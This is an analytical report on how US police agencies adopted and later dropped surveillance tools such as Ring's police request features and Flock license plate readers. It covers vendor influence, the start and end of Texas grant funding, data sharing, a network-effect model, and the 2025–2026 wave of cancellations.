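After Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, left in 2023, the new chief executive, Liz Hamren, ended police requests through the app in January 2024. Siminoff returned in 2025 and reversed the decision. Police now make these requests through Community Requests, which runs through Axon. Axon reviews each request and stores the footage that residents choose to share. Ring announced a similar link with Flock in October 2025, but the companies canceled it early in 2026 after public alarm over a Super Bowl commercial for a different Ring feature that finds lost dogs. Ring said the link had never gone live and would have taken too much time and money (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*). The Axon version continues (The Verge,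 *Ring's Flock breakup doesn't fix its real problem*).

These reversals are the clearest evidence of vendor influence in the Ring case. Thousands of agencies lost a way to get video, and could later regain one, because the company changed its leadership. No police department or council had to vote on either change.

### Do vendors also shape policy?

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, argues in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (2017) that because police now buy tools that private companies design and control, the companies' choices become police policy. Joh gives three examples. Makers of devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones required agencies to keep the devices secret, which made it harder for courts to rule on their use. Body camera companies make design decisions that affect how well the cameras can be used to hold officers accountable. Makers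 of data analysis software treat its workings as trade secrets, so the public can't check how the software works.

Joh's argument applies even if vendors didn't cause the purchase. A chief might choose a product freely and still find that its contract or default settings determine matters that a council would normally decide. Flock's standard terms, for example, gave it a perpetual license to disclose agencies' data for investigative purposes, and police in Boston demanded changes to them, Gioino reports. Lynnwood, Washington, turned on 25 Flock cameras on June 29, 2025, and then learned that a nationwide search feature allowed broader access to its data than it had authorized. According to an account on Techdirt, police had the feature disabled on July 8. Both cases support Joh's claim that vendors set the initial terms and settings, but they also show that agencies can change them once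 they notice.

Police depend more on vendors when their data sits on servers that private companies own. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed 18 police analysts and planners from 11 UK and three US forces, interviewed 12 employees of five predictive policing companies, and observed six trade shows. Police analysts could often build a forecasting model, but they couldn't maintain the software, connect it to old databases or deliver maps to officers every day, because that work requires a team of developers.

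Cloud hosting also changed what small departments could afford. A product manager told Marciniak that an early version of one company's software ran on a server at police headquarters. Installing it took as much work for a small department as for a large one, so the company couldn't lower the price much for small departments, and few of them bought it. Once the software moved to the cloud, small departments could use a system that government grants and larger customers had already paid for. A seller can thus raise the adoption rate without persuading anyone, and the effect would appear in the data as a sudden rise in adoption among small agencies.

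Marciniak worries that the same arrangement made it harder to change course, because departments that hand over crime analysis lose the staff who understand the data and could question the software's assumptions, such as that patrols are the right response to a cluster of crimes. The interviews support this as a risk but don't show how often it has happened, and many departments have been able to drop predictive policing.

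Sellers can also change a product to keep customers interested. One product manager said the company tried to surprise officers a little, because officers lost interest if the forecasts only repeated what they knew. That may have made the software more popular without making it more accurate. Stanley and Yu point to stronger forms of control, such as a company disabling a camera remotely during a dispute. They also note that Flock has been able to stop IPVM, a security research company, from testing its products. When a vendor can block outside testing, other agencies have less evidence to learn from.

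### Would agencies have adopted anyway?

Salespeople don't pick agencies at random, so comparing the agencies they visit with the rest can misstate their influence. Suppose a state has 1,000 agencies without plate readers, and a company's staff visit the 200 that seem most interested. Without visits, 20 percent of those would have bought cameras that year, and the visits raise this to 25 percent. Of the other 800, 5 percent buy. The visited agencies are five times as likely to adopt, but the visits caused only 10 of the 90 adoptions. If eager chiefs instead call the company themselves and salespeople spend their time on reluctant ones, the comparison could understate the effect of the visits.

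A list of partners has the same problem because it includes agencies that were already looking for a tool. Emails like the one to Portland show what a company tried, but they can't show how often such attempts work, because journalists usually request emails where they suspect something.

Flock doesn't seem to have created the demand for plate readers among large agencies. Most of them already had plate readers when Lum and colleagues published their survey in 2019, two years after Flock was founded, though older vendors may have influenced those purchases. Flock is more likely to have driven adoption among smaller agencies. It was active in more than 5,000 cities by March 2026, according to Gioino, whereas only about 3,000 agencies had plate readers of any brand in 2020. Most of those cities must have smaller agencies, since only 1,268 agencies in the country have 100 or more officers. The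 city and agency counts aren't fully comparable, because Flock may have only private customers in some cities.

Some cities have replaced Flock's plate readers with a rival's, which suggests that police demand for them doesn't come only from Flock's sales efforts. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Denver ended its use of Flock in February 2026 after a backlash and turned to Axon for plate readers. WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* reports that other cities that canceled have also signed with rivals, and Axon's chief executive says that more agencies are buying its readers. In December, DeFlock The USA's *Flock Layoffs, Axon’s Growth* (2026) described the two companies' fortunes as diverging. But Axon may have influenced some of the replacements, since it already had a relationship with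 many of these departments and was ready to step in.

Vendors argue that they inform agencies and meet a real need. The first claim is plausible because in a small department with no one to research products, a salesperson may be the only person who explains what a tool does and how to pay for it. Price supports the second claim. In the blog post *The Unblinking Network*, Hinds puts the price of a Flock camera at about $3,000 a year, much less than a detective's salary, and argues that low prices and police demand for evidence explain much of the spread.

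Hinds also cites a Flock-commissioned study of 123 agencies in which one additional camera per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1 percent increase in the rate of solving crimes. Hinds advises caution because Flock paid for the study. One additional camera per officer would also be a large purchase, costing a 50-officer department about $150,000 a year, far more than a small trial.

Vendors supply selective information. Ring publicized a Los Angeles neighborhood where burglaries fell 55 percent in the six months after 10 percent of homes got its cameras. In a Utah pilot, crime also fell after residents installed more of the cameras, but it fell further in a nearby comparison neighborhood. In April 2026, a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system could map where a vehicle had been, and a company executive said it didn't produce such a map of a person's movements.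 *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026), by two ACLU analysts, uses the exchange as an example of Flock misleading officials. The analysts oppose the technology, but even if they are wrong about this exchange, a council that relies on the seller for technical facts would have trouble catching a mistake.

### What sales data would settle

To measure how much vendors drive adoption, researchers need to know who made the first sales contact as well as when, because a chief who already wants cameras will contact the company before buying them. They also need records of failed pitches, with each agency's size, budget and crime rate, so they can compare agencies that received the same offer and answered differently. For trials, the most useful data are the share that became paid contracts and what agencies did next if they asked for a trial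 but didn't get one.

Vendors' sales software already holds most of the data needed to measure their influence on adoption. Records of changes in sales territories would be especially useful. If a representative quits and the job stays empty for six months, agencies in that territory stop getting sales calls for a reason unrelated to their own plans. A drop in first adoptions there, but not in neighboring territories, would measure the calls' effect. If those agencies adopted a year later instead, the calls had changed only the timing.

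Axon's decision to stop supporting its link with Flock for new shared customers could serve as a similar test without either company's cooperation. Researchers could use public contracts to compare agencies that had Axon body-worn cameras but no plate readers on July 24, 2025, with similar agencies that used another company's cameras. If the Axon customers then bought fewer Flock readers than the other agencies but just as many plate readers overall, the vendors were competing over existing demand. If they bought fewer plate readers overall, the link had been creating some of the adoption. The growing opposition to Flock would affect both groups, so it shouldn't distort the comparison much unless Axon's customers are concentrated where opposition is strongest.

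## How do shared money and shared data spread the tools?

Vendors can discount a tool, and other governments can help pay for it. Governments can also share their data, which may make a tool more useful to each agency that joins or spare an agency from buying it. Texas is the clearest test of shared money because the state began paying for plate readers in 2023 and stopped abruptly in August 2026.

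### Where the money comes from

Federal grants are the largest source of shared money. The Department of Homeland Security's main grant program for states and cities offered about $1 billion in fiscal year 2024, and the Justice Department's Byrne grants add a few hundred million dollars a year. Agencies can also spend this money on radios, training and much else, so the totals don't show how much goes to surveillance tools. A spokesman for Texas governor Greg Abbott told The Texas Tribune that most of the money cities get for plate readers is federal, but gave no figures.

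State grants are usually smaller and more specific. Young County, Texas, won $78,400 for Flock cameras on the condition that it add $19,600 of its own, a fifth of the project's $98,000 cost, according to The Graham Leader's *City council shuts down license plate reader cameras*. Cameras that county commissioners would reject at full price can seem worth buying at a fifth of it.

Police can often keep some of the cash and property they seize in criminal cases, and they can spend this money without competing with parks or road repairs for local funds. Hoodline's *Parker County Greenlights AI License Plate Spy Cameras to Hunt Thieves* (2026) reports that Texas county commissioners, in one decision, let their sheriff buy plate readers with seized assets and apply for a state grant.

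Police foundations, private charities that raise money for a department, can pay for tools outside the public budget. In 2007, the retailer Target gave the Los Angeles Police Foundation $200,000 for data analysis software that the city's police wanted from the company Palantir, so the department did not have to ask the city council for the money.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of any of these sources on the adoption of surveillance technology. As with sales visits, the agencies that get grants were often interested already, so they would probably have bought more cameras than other agencies even without the money.

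### Texas turns the money on

In 2023, the Texas Legislature voted unanimously to add $1 a year to car insurance costs to fight the theft of catalytic converters, the exhaust parts that thieves sell for their metals. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small state agency, had put at least $30 million of the proceeds into Flock cameras. The fee's Senate author and House sponsor both said lawmakers had never discussed cameras.

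Before spending the money, the authority asked law enforcement agencies how best to use it. Plate readers were by far their top choice, ahead of overtime for investigators and more training. The authority's chair, Miguel Rodriguez, who is also Laredo's police chief, said in August 2023 that he hoped to "cover the entire state."

The authority made at least 95 grants to help local agencies buy and maintain about 2,000 cameras. It also paid the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, $15.9 million to install nearly 1,200 more. Local grants ranged from $7,000 for two cameras in Bellmead to almost $1.7 million for 201 in Dallas, and they funded all 165 cameras in Laredo's network and all 150 in El Paso's.

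In December 2023, a Flock spokesperson said the company had about 7,500 cameras in Texas. By August 2026, volunteers at DeFlock, a group that maps plate readers, had found about 13,000. If all 3,200 cameras tied to the insurance fee were additions, they would make up roughly 58 percent of the increase. The share could be lower because some grants maintained existing cameras. It could also be higher because 124 of the authority's grants had no clear public record of what they bought, so the Tribune probably missed some purchases.

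Even a precise count of cameras wouldn't show how many agencies adopted plate readers because of the grants, since some agencies already had them. Dallas used its grant to go from 100 cameras to 300, and Cibolo, a city of 36,000 near San Antonio, went from 11 to 52. Networks funded entirely by grants, as in Laredo and El Paso, are more likely to include adoptions that wouldn't have happened without the grants.

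Cibolo also shows how grant money and neighbors' influence can work together. A police lieutenant told the authority's board that surrounding communities had started looking at the cameras through the grant program, "so we started looking as well." An event history analysis would count this as a neighbor effect. It partly was one, but Cibolo and its neighbors were also applying to the same fund.

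### Texas turns the money off

On August 27, 2026, as The Texas Tribune was preparing to publish these findings, Abbott ordered state agencies to stop paying for Flock cameras. His office confirmed the order the next day. The authority had already awarded local agencies more than $10.9 million for Flock cameras and software in 2027, according to the Tribune.

Agencies responded quickly to the Texas funding freeze. Runnels (2026), in *Texas funding freeze forces cities to address Flock use*, counted at least 14 cities and counties that had shut off more than 900 cameras by September 24, and three cities that had refused to take theirs down. The Institute for Justice (2026), a nonprofit law firm that is suing over police use of plate readers, lists in its database 284 local governments that have canceled plate reader contracts since the start of 2025. It attributes three of the Texas entries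 from September to the freeze: Hewitt ended its contract, Plano turned off its cameras, and the sheriff of Stephens County canceled plans to install some.

But the freeze came during a wider backlash, so these cities might have canceled anyway. Agencies in states with no such order were canceling at the same time. Pflugerville's council had voted to cancel two days before the order. Liberty Hill canceled in September after several residents spoke out. Earlier, Bandera and Hood County had ended their contracts after installation problems and a public uproar, even though both had received grants for their cameras.

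A better comparison is between cameras in the same city, since residents were equally angry about all of them. *Dallas "cancels" most Flock cameras amid blowback* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dallas shut off 321 cameras that state grants had paid for and planned to keep the more than 300 others. Houston also turned off its grant-funded cameras and left much of its network running. The Dallas police still wanted the cameras they were losing, and *Dallas Police looking for ways to keep over 300 Flock cameras operational* (Freemon and Yager, 2026) describes a search for other ways to run them. In these two cities, grant money affected how many cameras police had, but not whether they had any.

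In Elgin, a small city east of Austin, the order had an effect beyond cutting state money. A state grant of about $63,000 a year paid for 12 cameras and a trailer, while the city spent $39,000 on 13 more cameras. The police chief, Chris Noble, paused the whole program, including the part the city paid for, and told the Elgin Courier that it was a good time "to follow the governor's lead." Officials elsewhere may also have followed the governor's lead while citing only the lost funding.

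Laredo now has to decide whether its cameras are worth the full price, a decision it never faced under the grant. Keeping all 165 would cost about $1 million a year, or a little under $4 per resident. The city council voted 7–2 to put the question to residents in a nonbinding referendum in May 2027.

### Chicago opens its data warehouse

In the early 2000s, the Chicago Police Department gave other criminal justice agencies access to parts of its new data warehouse, a central store of police records within a system called CLEAR. The warehouse wasn't an AI tool, but it let researchers see unusually clearly how agencies respond to shared data. Chicago offered every suburban department the same free access, so differences in price or sales effort couldn't explain why some joined before others.

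Researchers with federal funding studied municipal police departments in northeastern Illinois. They tracked adoption over time, surveyed the departments to see which traits were associated with joining, and separately measured how much each department used the system after it joined.

Departments were more likely to join the system if they took part in professional networks beyond their own town, had experience with law enforcement databases, and had staff with the skills to use them. How heavily a department then used the system depended on its resources and its experience with it. Joining and heavy use were largely independent of each other.

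Joining a free system takes contacts and know-how more than money, because someone has to hear about it, see the point and get the chief to agree. Using it every day takes computers, time and officers who have learned what it can do for a case. A well-connected chief can sign up a department whose detectives never log in, so membership lists can overstate how widely a tool is used, as Ring's list of police partners did.

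Use of the system still grew rapidly overall. The researchers gave three likely reasons: access was free, an "evangelist" from the Chicago police promoted the system much as a sales representative would, and the system mainly helped detectives, who have high standing in policing, without changing how departments worked. The study can't separate the effects of these reasons because every department had the same host and the same price.

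CIO's *Taking IT to the Street* reports that many departments that joined CLEAR added their own arrest records, so later members could search more than Chicago's files. It also reports that Chicago demonstrated the system to police in Los Angeles and Washington, and that Washington's chief, Charles Ramsey, praised it to his force's leaders as the best practice in the country. Washington was only exploring CLEAR at the time, so his praise is evidence of Chicago's standing rather than of adoption.

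### Capabilities an agency never bought

Facial recognition spreads easily through shared data because one agency can hold the software and photos while others submit searches. For example, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs a system that more than 200 other agencies have been able to search. Each agency needs a login and permission, but not a software contract.

Flock's search tool also lets agencies share data, but each agency supplies its own cameras as well as using those of other agencies. An officer enters a plate number or a vehicle description, such as make and color, and chooses how widely to search. Agencies that opt in to the national lookup can search one another's data from anywhere in the country. The system records which agency searched and the reason the officer gave.

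Those records can surprise the officials who paid for the cameras. Sam Aly, a resident of the Austin suburb of Pflugerville, requested his city's records. Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, reports that 459 outside agencies searched the city's cameras 1,597,918 times between February 16 and August 15, while Pflugerville's own police searched them 5,078 times. The city had told residents that nationwide sharing was off. Only 83 of the outside agencies had formal data-sharing agreements with the city, according to KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026).

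A single wide search covers many agencies' cameras and probably appears in each one's records, so the 1.6 million figure doesn't mean that outside police looked for cars in Pflugerville that many times. A corporal from Coweta County, Georgia, whose office searched the Texas state police's cameras 6,700 times in June, told The Texas Tribune that all of those searches were national in scope. The Pflugerville total is a much better measure of how open the cameras were than of how much outside police needed them.

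The state police network was even more open. In June 2026, 3,075 agencies searched it about 615,000 times, and nearly half of those searches came from outside Texas. The state police had said that only agencies with signed agreements could use the network, and 206 Texas departments had one. After the Tribune asked about the discrepancy, the state police said that agencies without agreements had been able to look up full plate numbers, and that they would end that access.

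Federal agencies have used local cameras too. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Flock admitted in 2025 to pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, although its chief executive had earlier denied having federal contracts. Flock says the pilots have ended and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has no direct access. But local officers have run searches, apparently for federal agencies, and entered reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration."

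Texas state police records from June list immigration-related reasons for 111 searches, or about one in 5,500. This is a minimum, since officers write their own reasons and can choose vaguer ones. By then, Flock had added filters for some terms and a menu of offense types, but Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that an officer could pick a more acceptable option from the menu.

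Sharing can also let police get around a local decision against the cameras. Austin ended its Flock contract in 2025, but the state police run cameras on state roads in the city and share some of the data with Austin police in joint investigations. Rodriguez, the grant authority's chair, suggested in April 2026 that the state police put cameras on state land in places that don't want Flock, adding that "there's nothing that they can tell us." When the state froze the funding, the state police stopped installing cameras but kept using the ones they had.

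A count of contracts would list Austin as having dropped plate readers, though its officers can still get some plate reader data. The count would also leave out a department that has never owned a camera but signs an agreement to search the state's network, even though this report counts that as adoption.

### Network effects

A toy model shows how much the network effect of shared data could matter.

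In a simple example, 100 agencies are each deciding whether to join a shared surveillance tool. Agency 1 gets benefits worth 1 from its own cameras, agency 2 gets benefits worth 2, and so on up to agency 100. Joining costs 90. Each other member's data adds k to an agency's benefit, and the agency joins if its total benefit is at least 90.

If k is zero, only the 11 agencies from 90 to 100 join. If k is 0.5, those 11 members add 5.5 to the tool's value for everyone else, which is enough to bring in agencies 85 to 89. The 16 members now add 8, which brings in three more agencies. Two more join one at a time, and adoption stops at 21. Agency 79 doesn't join because it would get 79 from its own cameras and 10.5 from the others, for a total of 89.5, just short of the cost.

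If k is 1, the first 11 members add 11, enough to bring in the next 11 agencies. Those 11 bring in 11 more, and so on until all 100 have joined.

| Value that each member adds for the others (k) | Agencies that join at a cost of 90 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 |

The full network can also collapse when k is 1. If the cost rises from 90 to 100, nobody leaves, because even agency 1 gets a benefit of 100, with 1 from its own cameras and 99 from the other members. If the cost rises to 101, agency 1 leaves. Agency 2 then gets 2 from its own cameras and 98 from the others, which is also 100, so it leaves too. Each departure lowers the next agency's benefit to 100, until every agency has left.

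The tipping is this sharp only because the agencies' own values are evenly spaced, one point apart, so each agency that joins or leaves changes the total by just enough to move the next one. Real agencies' values are less evenly spaced. If 50 of the agencies got nothing from their own cameras, the cascade would stop once the other 50 had joined, because their data would be worth only 50 to each remaining agency, which is less than the cost of 90. A few big departments that valued their own cameras at 150 would stay no matter how many others left.

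In the model, whether a temporary grant has lasting effects can depend on the strength of the network effect. Suppose k is 0.5 and a state pays half the cost, so that joining costs an agency 45. All 100 agencies eventually join. When the grant ends and the cost returns to 90, 40 leave at once, which makes the tool less valuable to the rest, and membership falls back to 21. With a stronger network effect, the gains could last. If k were 1.2 and the cost 110, no agency would join first, since even agency 100 would get only 100 from joining alone. A grant that cut the cost to 90 would bring everyone in, and they would all stay after it ended because the other members' data would then be worth more than the full cost.

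Texas looks more like the case in which membership falls back, but the comparison is loose because the backlash was happening at the same time. Round Rock, near Austin, had used plate readers since 2010 when its council unanimously approved a $181,250 contract in June 2025 to add 40 more with help from a state grant, according to Community Impact's *Round Rock expands license plate reader network with Flock contract* (2025). In September 2026, its police chief, Allen Banks, told KUT he had no plans to stop.

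On December 3, Banks ended the department's use of Flock. The state grant had paid for 30 of the city's 63 cameras, according to *Round Rock police end Flock use immediately as grant funding expires* (2026), a story on FlockAware, a site that maps plate readers. Banks said the program no longer worked as designed after losing those cameras and with neighboring agencies leaving the system. In the model's terms, the cost rose as the value fell. Banks also mentioned plate reader bills that Texas lawmakers had filed, so even here the network effect is only part of the explanation.

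Richmond, Virginia, had a similar experience without a funding freeze like Texas's. In October, its mayor said the city wouldn't renew its Flock contract because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighboring Henrico County ended its own contract that month. A mayor might prefer this explanation to conceding that the tool's critics were right, but the claim can be checked against Flock's records of how often Richmond's searches found cars on other agencies' cameras.

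Nobody has published an estimate of k for plate readers, and the model leaves out two things that would lower k. The first is that agencies can benefit without joining. When suspects allegedly went on a shooting spree across Austin in 2026, police cameras in nearby Manor helped Austin's officers find them, although Austin had given up its own cameras. A city that can count on its neighbors' cameras has less reason to pay for its own. Manor has since dropped its program as well.

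The second is that each new member can search the others' data as well as add to it. Detectives see 459 agencies sharing data mostly as a source of leads, while city councils see that the officers in those agencies don't answer to the city. Hutto, another Austin suburb, ended its use of Flock in September because partner agencies that searched its data were not bound by the Hutto police's rules.

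## Why do agencies drop tools they have adopted?

Few of the local governments that dropped license plate readers in 2025 and 2026 said that the cameras had failed to help police. Most of those that gave a reason cited opposition from residents or doubts about who could search the data. The evidence comes mainly from advocacy groups that counted cancellations as they happened. These groups want fewer cameras, so they had much more reason to record cancellations than renewals.

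### The wave, month by month

The Institute for Justice gives the month of each cancellation. Its list covers January 2025 to October 22, 2026, but the first entries are from June 2025.

| Month | Cancellations | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2 | Austin, Texas |
| July 2025 | 0 | |
| August 2025 | 2 | Oak Park, Illinois, after a state investigation of data sharing |
| September 2025 | 2 | Evanston, Illinois, also after a state investigation |
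| October 2025 | 3 | Hays County, Texas |
| November 2025 | 2 | Verona, Wisconsin |
| December 2025 | 10 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, and four governments in Oregon |
| January 2026 | 7 | Santa Cruz, California |
| February 2026 | 5 | Mountain View, California |
| March 2026 | 4 | Ithaca, New York |
| April 2026 | 7 | Oshkosh, Wisconsin, one day after approving its contract |
| May 2026 | 8 | El Cerrito, California |
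| June 2026 | 5 | Fort Collins, Colorado |
| July 2026 | 22 | Harrisonburg, Virginia |
| August 2026 | 86 | Saint Paul, Minnesota |
| September 2026 | 89 | El Paso, Texas |
| October 1–22, 2026 | 30 | Richmond, Virginia |

The list has 57 entries through June 2026 and 227 for the next four months. Two of the 284 are duplicates, because Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, each appear twice.

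Two rounds of bad news came before the cancellations. Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, traces the controversy to 404 Media's 2025 reports that local officers had run Flock searches for ICE, and that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had an abortion. The second round was about officers using the system for personal searches, and Fortune (2026) described a flurry of these cases in mid-August 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*, reports that a Washington Post investigation that month found more than 50 officers who had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, some of them for tracking former partners.

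The reasons given in the Institute's entries changed at about the same time. Five of the 36 entries from the first half of 2026 mention ICE or federal access, compared with one of the 227 since then. At least eight entries since July mention misuse or abuse, and no earlier entry does.

October's 30 cancellations in 22 days work out to about 42 for a full month, half of September's total. Part of the drop may disappear as the Institute finds cancellations it missed. The agencies with the most doubts may also have left already. Cancellations continued, though. Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 against renewal on November 9 after dozens of residents spoke (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously to cancel a week later. On December 2, the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract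 expire on December 25 (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026).

### Why the counts differ

TechSpot (2026) reports that Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock since 2021, including 165 in 2026 and 90 in August alone. The Institute's total of 284 is higher mostly because it covers almost two more months. At the end of August, the Institute's list had 165 entries, 144 of them from 2026.

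For the same eight months, Secure Justice counted 165 and the Institute 144. Their different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and covers institutions as well as local governments. The Institute leaves out agencies that only paused their cameras or changed vendors. For August, when most of the decisions were outright cancellations, the two counts nearly agree, at 90 and 86.

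Other counts are lower. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an ACLU count of more than 55 localities in the year to mid-July, close to the Institute's 57 through June. In late August, DeFlock counted more than 90 cities, even though it included cities that had rejected a contract.

All of these counts probably miss some places. The ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, last updated on November 18, names seven government bodies in Dane County, Wisconsin, that had left Flock by July 2026. The Institute lists three of them. In Minnesota, the ACLU lists ten cancellations from June to September and the Institute lists eight; seven appear on both lists. If the two groups had searched independently, the best estimate of the true number would be 10 × 8 ÷ 7, or about 11, and the Institute would have found about 70 percent of them.

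At that rate, the national total by late October would be about 400 instead of 282. This is a rough estimate based on one state. It could be too low because both groups probably rely on the same news stories and miss the same small towns, or too high if some of the ACLU's cases are pauses or vendor changes, which the Institute leaves out on purpose.

### What share of Flock's customers left?

TechSpot reports that Flock's spokesperson told reporters around the end of August that the company had signed about ten new city partnerships for every nonrenewal in 2026. The company didn't say how many new customers it had.

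The claim of ten new cities per nonrenewal depends on what counts as a nonrenewal. Of the Institute's 144 entries for January through August, only 34 are contracts that a government let expire or stopped funding. Most of the rest ended early. Counting only the 34 implies about 340 new cities, while counting all 144 implies about 1,440, more than a quarter of the 5,000 communities that Flock said used its products. The smaller number is more plausible, but it would mean the ratio excludes three-quarters of the departures.

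Flock could have been gaining customers even as it cut jobs, since it may have hired for faster growth than it got. The company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs on December 2 after slower-than-expected growth (ABC News, *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards*, 2026). It had already reduced its headcount by 18 percent in October through voluntary departures (Primack, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, 2026). But the ten-to-one ratio predates September, the worst month for cancellations, so it is weak evidence about the year as a whole.

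Flock Safety says it serves more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses. Based on those counts, the Institute's 282 distinct cancellations give an exit rate of 5.6 percent of agencies or 4.7 percent of communities. With the rough total of 400, the rate would be 8 percent of agencies.

Based on a total of 5,000 agencies, about 0.12 percent left per month in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.4 percent a year. In August and September, about 1.75 percent left per month. If that had continued for a year, 19 percent would have left.

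None of these denominators fits the cancellations exactly. Flock doesn't define a community, and its customers include retailers and homeowners' associations, so a town may count as a community even if its police have no contract. A police department and a sheriff's office in the same place may be two agencies but one community. The Institute's list of cancellations also includes 15 contracts that governments canceled before any cameras were in use, along with several free trials, and Flock may never have counted these as customers. Measuring by cameras would give a different result again, because the list counts a town with four cameras the same as El Paso with 150.

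### The reasons officials gave

The table sorts the Institute's 284 entries by the main reason in each.

| Main stated reason | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public opposition or lost trust | 105 | 37% |
| Privacy, legal concerns or data security | 35 | 12% |
| Cost or usefulness | 18 | 6% |
| Outside or federal access to the data | 15 | 5% |
| State action | 14 | 5% |
| Misuse or errors | 12 | 4% |
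| Distrust of the vendor | 10 | 4% |
| No reason, or another reason | 75 | 26% |

The sorting is approximate because many entries mention several reasons. The first row also overlaps with the others. When a sheriff cancels because residents objected, they may have objected to misuse, federal access or cost. The 12 entries for misuse therefore understate how much misuse mattered.

Most entries are the Institute's own one-line summaries, and about one in five quotes an official. In Martinsville, Virginia, the police chief said, "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system." A quotation like this is first-hand evidence of the reason the chief gave publicly, which may not be the full reason. Blaming public opinion lets a chief end a program without admitting that it was a mistake.

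Some reasons were more practical. King William County, Virginia, canceled after vandals damaged its cameras, and the sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew after thieves took half of that county's cameras. Maries County, Missouri, dropped Flock after its representatives missed a meeting with county officials.

Very few agencies that dropped plate readers said the cameras didn't work. Salida, Colorado, cited a lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited a low recovery rate for stolen vehicles as well as constitutional questions. Itasca County, Minnesota, called the program "easy money to cut." Evidence on crime seems to have mattered little in decisions to drop plate readers, about as little as it did in decisions to adopt them.

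Flock's new safeguards don't seem to have persuaded many doubters. Gioino reports that by late August, the company had cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and begun requiring officers to enter a case code before searching, but 89 governments canceled the next month. One was Barnstable, Massachusetts, where the council voted 7–3 to leave because the safeguards still "fell short." Some of the new rules had not yet taken effect, since Flock planned to make them mandatory by January 1.

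### Does dropping spread?

The mechanisms that spread a tool could also spread its rejection. The clearest evidence is for agencies learning from what happens elsewhere. Tempe, Arizona, found no misuse in its monthly audits, and its mayor said the cameras had helped police, but the city shut them off because "the risk of misuse is too great." It was probably responding to cases in other places. The police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, told the council that Flock's dealings with other municipalities had greatly reduced his trust in the company. By contrast, departments that dropped predictive policing software mostly cited their own experience with it.

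The signs of emulation are weaker. By the fall, the burden of making the case had shifted to the police in many places, a kind of change that Gilardi treats as one such sign. Wellesley, Massachusetts, ended a two-year trial about a year early because the landscape had changed "overwhelmingly." A town might end its program because its contract with Flock has become embarrassing, whatever it thinks of the cameras, but officials rarely give that reason.

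Richmond, Virginia, is the only place on the Institute's list that cited other governments' departures as its reason. Its mayor called the tool "less useful" after they left. Similarly, in Dickinson County, Michigan, the sheriff covered all the cameras after a drug enforcement team ended its contract. If departures were leading to more departures across the whole network, cancellations should have sped up as it shrank, but they slowed in October, when the national network had lost only about 6 percent of its agencies. Departures could matter much more to a city whose neighbors had left, since nearby cameras are the most likely to spot a local suspect.

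Some governments decided together to cancel. Five agencies in and around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, said in a joint statement that they were leaving because their data had been shared out of state. The Institute lists them as five cancellations, and an event history analysis that treated them as independent would overstate the evidence that one agency's exit led to another's. In Oregon, by contrast, Springfield canceled after revelations in neighboring Eugene, and that order suggests that events in Eugene influenced Springfield's decision.

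Activists may also have helped spread cancellations, as salespeople helped spread adoption. After Wilmington, Delaware, removed its cameras, the state's ACLU affiliate wrote to every other Delaware city with Flock cameras and urged them to do the same. The Rhode Island affiliate mailed more than 1,000 letters to its members, and six towns there canceled between July and October. A campaign that moves through a state can make towns appear to follow one another, as a sales representative can.

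The main rival explanation is that agencies reacted separately to the same national news. The timing supports this, since cancellations roughly quadrupled from July to August, the month the misuse stories spread. On August 26, Tempe, where about 63 percent of voters back Democrats, announced that it was leaving. Three hours later, so did Cave Creek, a Republican-leaning town nearby. Cave Creek had enough time to notice Tempe's decision but hardly enough to learn from it, and it had its own grievance because someone had stolen one of its cameras.

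Politicians in Washington also appear to have been responding to a shared event. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of Flock, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised legislation against it. The Republican governors of Texas and Florida restricted the cameras within days. In a Georgia poll from the fall, 51 percent of voters opposed police use of surveillance cameras and 43 percent supported it (Wenk, 2026, *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce*). Democrats were more opposed than Republicans, but there was opposition in both parties.

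One possible reason is that the news coverage changed. The first stories, about immigration searches, mainly alarmed people on the left, while later ones, about officers stalking former partners, alarmed nearly everyone. The later stories may have given conservative sheriffs and councils a reason to drop the tools without having to oppose immigration enforcement.

But cancellations came at different times in different states, which is not what a single national shock should produce. Massachusetts had 14 cancellations in August and seven in September. Wisconsin had one in August and 14 in September, or ten if the joint statement counts as a single decision. Massachusetts accounts for about 10 percent of the cancellations but only about 2 percent of the country's people. Texas, where the state cut off grant money, has 11 percent of the cancellations and 11 percent of the country's police agencies.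 Without Flock's customer numbers by state, nobody can tell how much of the difference between states comes from some having more contracts to cancel.

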